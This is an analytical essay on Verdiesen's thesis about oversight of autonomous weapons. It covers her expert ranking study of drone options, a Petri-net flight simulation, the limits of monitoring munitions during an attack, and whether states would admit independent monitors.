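The people who set the 99% limit meant it to apply to each person. The drone met the requirement as engineers had written it, so a monitor who checked only that requirement would have found no breach. The reviewers noticed the error because they compared the individual figures with the norm's purpose.

Verdiesen uses this case to show how a review could improve the next deployment. An outside auditing committee traces the fault to the technical requirement, the manufacturer corrects it, and a weapons review committee reassesses the drone before it flies again. She recommends that states agree on a standard procedure for these Article 36 reviews. Few states have a formal procedure, and those that do follow different ones.

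### How the thesis tested its proposals

Verdiesen interviewed a Delft professor about the framework's academic relevance. She also interviewed a researcher at the Netherlands' aerospace centre and two air force drone operators about current missions. She then invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons or closely related subjects to discuss the road-clearing drone. Fourteen took part in two online sessions, and 12 gave usable answers. They included military personnel, researchers, policymakers and people from industry.

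The participants ranked six options, discussed the values at stake, and ranked the options again. The table shows the group's ranking, with 1 as the most acceptable.

| Option | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The drone only warns the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| It detects weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| It also identifies the people by their faces, and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
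| It detects weapons and attacks by itself | 4 | 5 |
| It identifies the people by their faces and attacks by itself | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the evidence is weak. Two neighbouring options changed places in a group of 12, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. Most participants said they had not changed their ranking, or had not meant to. The more informative result is that in both rounds the group preferred every option that left the decision to a person, though 12 invited experts cannot represent armed forces or the public.

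Participants in the discussion also disagreed about the figure of 99%. An expert in computer vision thought it too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. If an army used the Glass Box, the requirements it set could therefore depend a good deal on whom it invited to the interpretation stage. Afterwards, Verdiesen asked four other experts to reflect on the results. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their work.

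The other test was a computer simulation of planning and evaluating a drone flight. The drone was an unarmed surveillance aircraft because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon. Verdiesen used a *coloured Petri net*, a model in which tokens move through a network of steps and each step can happen only when the right tokens are present. Before the flight, the planners check the map, the weather and three limits: the area of operations, a restricted zone, and a place where the enemy could interfere electronically. If the map is missing, the process returns to request one. After the flight, a person compares the drone's path with the limits and records any breach in a debrief report.

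Verdiesen calls this a toy example. It shows that people can set limits before a flight and check afterwards whether they were kept, but not how many breaches they would catch in practice. She says she lacked the time for a structured validation of either the simulation or the framework. She suggests two ways to evaluate the simulation, a software analysis of all the states it can reach and a review by drone experts, and leaves both to others.

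The two tests were also separate. The experts discussed values for an armed drone, but Verdiesen did not turn them into requirements. The simulation instead started from norms the Dutch defence ministry already had, so nobody has yet tried the whole chain from value to observation.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation assumes no communication during the flight. Verdiesen puts the coordinates of the limits in block 2 of the grid and the check of the flight path in block 8. Both blocks belong to the period of use, but people load the coordinates before take-off and check the path after landing. She treats block 5 as the black box. The demonstration therefore closes neither gap, and she proposes monitoring during flight as future work.

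### Detecting a breach during an attack

If an army did monitor its munitions in flight, this would help only if someone could act on what the monitor found. Twenty of the hypothetical munitions, searching full squares without supervision, strike 80 wrong vehicles an hour on average. If a monitor realises after 15 minutes, from the pictures they transmit, that something is wrong, the munitions will already have struck about 20 wrong vehicles.

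If the munitions can transmit but not receive, they will strike about 60 more in the remaining 45 minutes, whatever the monitor reports. If they can receive, and the monitor needs ten minutes to persuade the commander to suspend them, they will strike about 13 more. A monitor with the authority to suspend them at once could prevent most of those 13 strikes.

Monitoring can achieve more between missions. If the report leads the army to ground the munitions until engineers have corrected the fault, it prevents the 80 wrong strikes that would have occurred in the next hour. This is feedback control, with the army as the controller and one measurement per mission. It can improve the weapon over time, but each correction comes too late for the people whose deaths revealed the fault.

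### Would a state admit an independent monitor?

International monitoring during combat seems very unlikely. An outside monitor with a live feed would learn where an army's munitions were and how much the army knew about its enemy, so a government would worry about leaks. A monitor who could halt an attack would also share command. In Geneva, Russia insisted that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and many states that want stricter rules would probably still refuse to let foreigners watch their attacks as they happen.

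A national monitor is more plausible. In work on international institutions that Verdiesen and her co-authors cite, the lawyer Erika de Wet describes three forms of oversight. In *vertical* oversight, a higher body can sanction a lower one, while *horizontal* oversight is often voluntary and relies mostly on social pressure. In *intermediate* oversight, a body outside the hierarchy has a formal mandate and often reports to someone higher up. A parliament could create an intermediate body of security-cleared inspectors to watch operations and report to the minister or the prosecutor. The inspectors would be independent of the commander but not of the state. The Dutch military already sends its after-action reports to the public prosecutor, so such a body would extend an existing practice to an earlier stage.

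A less intrusive arrangement would be to send each munition's data straight to a server that the unit cannot alter, and to keep the data sealed until a review. Nobody would watch the attack, but the record would address one of the framework's concerns about block 2, that without independent monitoring a forum cannot confirm what happened. This would not work for a munition that cannot transmit. An inspector could still watch the operator of such a munition, but would learn no more than the operator does about what it was striking.

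### Power over the weapon or over people

Most of the nine blocks concern people. The governance blocks direct and review them, and the socio-technical blocks before and after an attack limit what they may do and hold them accountable for the result. Block 7 gives people power over the weapon, but only before launch. In block 8, the weapon's software runs the feedback loop. Block 5 covers human influence over the weapon during an attack, and it is empty for a fully autonomous weapon.

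Filling block 2 would not change this. If the munition has no receiver, an order to spare the launcher beside the school still has no effect, even if an independent monitor prompted it. More inspectors might bring the warning sooner, but they could not deliver it to the munition. The additional layer adds checks on people but does not supply the missing power over the munition.

Verdiesen prefers oversight to meaningful human control partly because ordinary notions of control involve being able to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody can do after launching such a weapon. Her thesis also repeats the remark that power-oriented control does not explicitly include power over nonhuman systems. She still claims that combining the three layers "may ensure solid controllability" as well as accountability. The claim about accountability is plausible, but the one about controllability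 holds only for what people decide before launch or between missions.

A defender of the framework could reply that checks on people can create power over the weapon. A weapons review committee could reject any munition that searches for more than a few minutes without a working receiver, and a ministry could refuse to buy one. The operator would then have some ongoing control because an institution had required it earlier. This is probably the governance layer's most useful contribution to control during an attack. The mission mandates in block 1 do not currently cover the use of weapons, so they would need to change to include such a rule.
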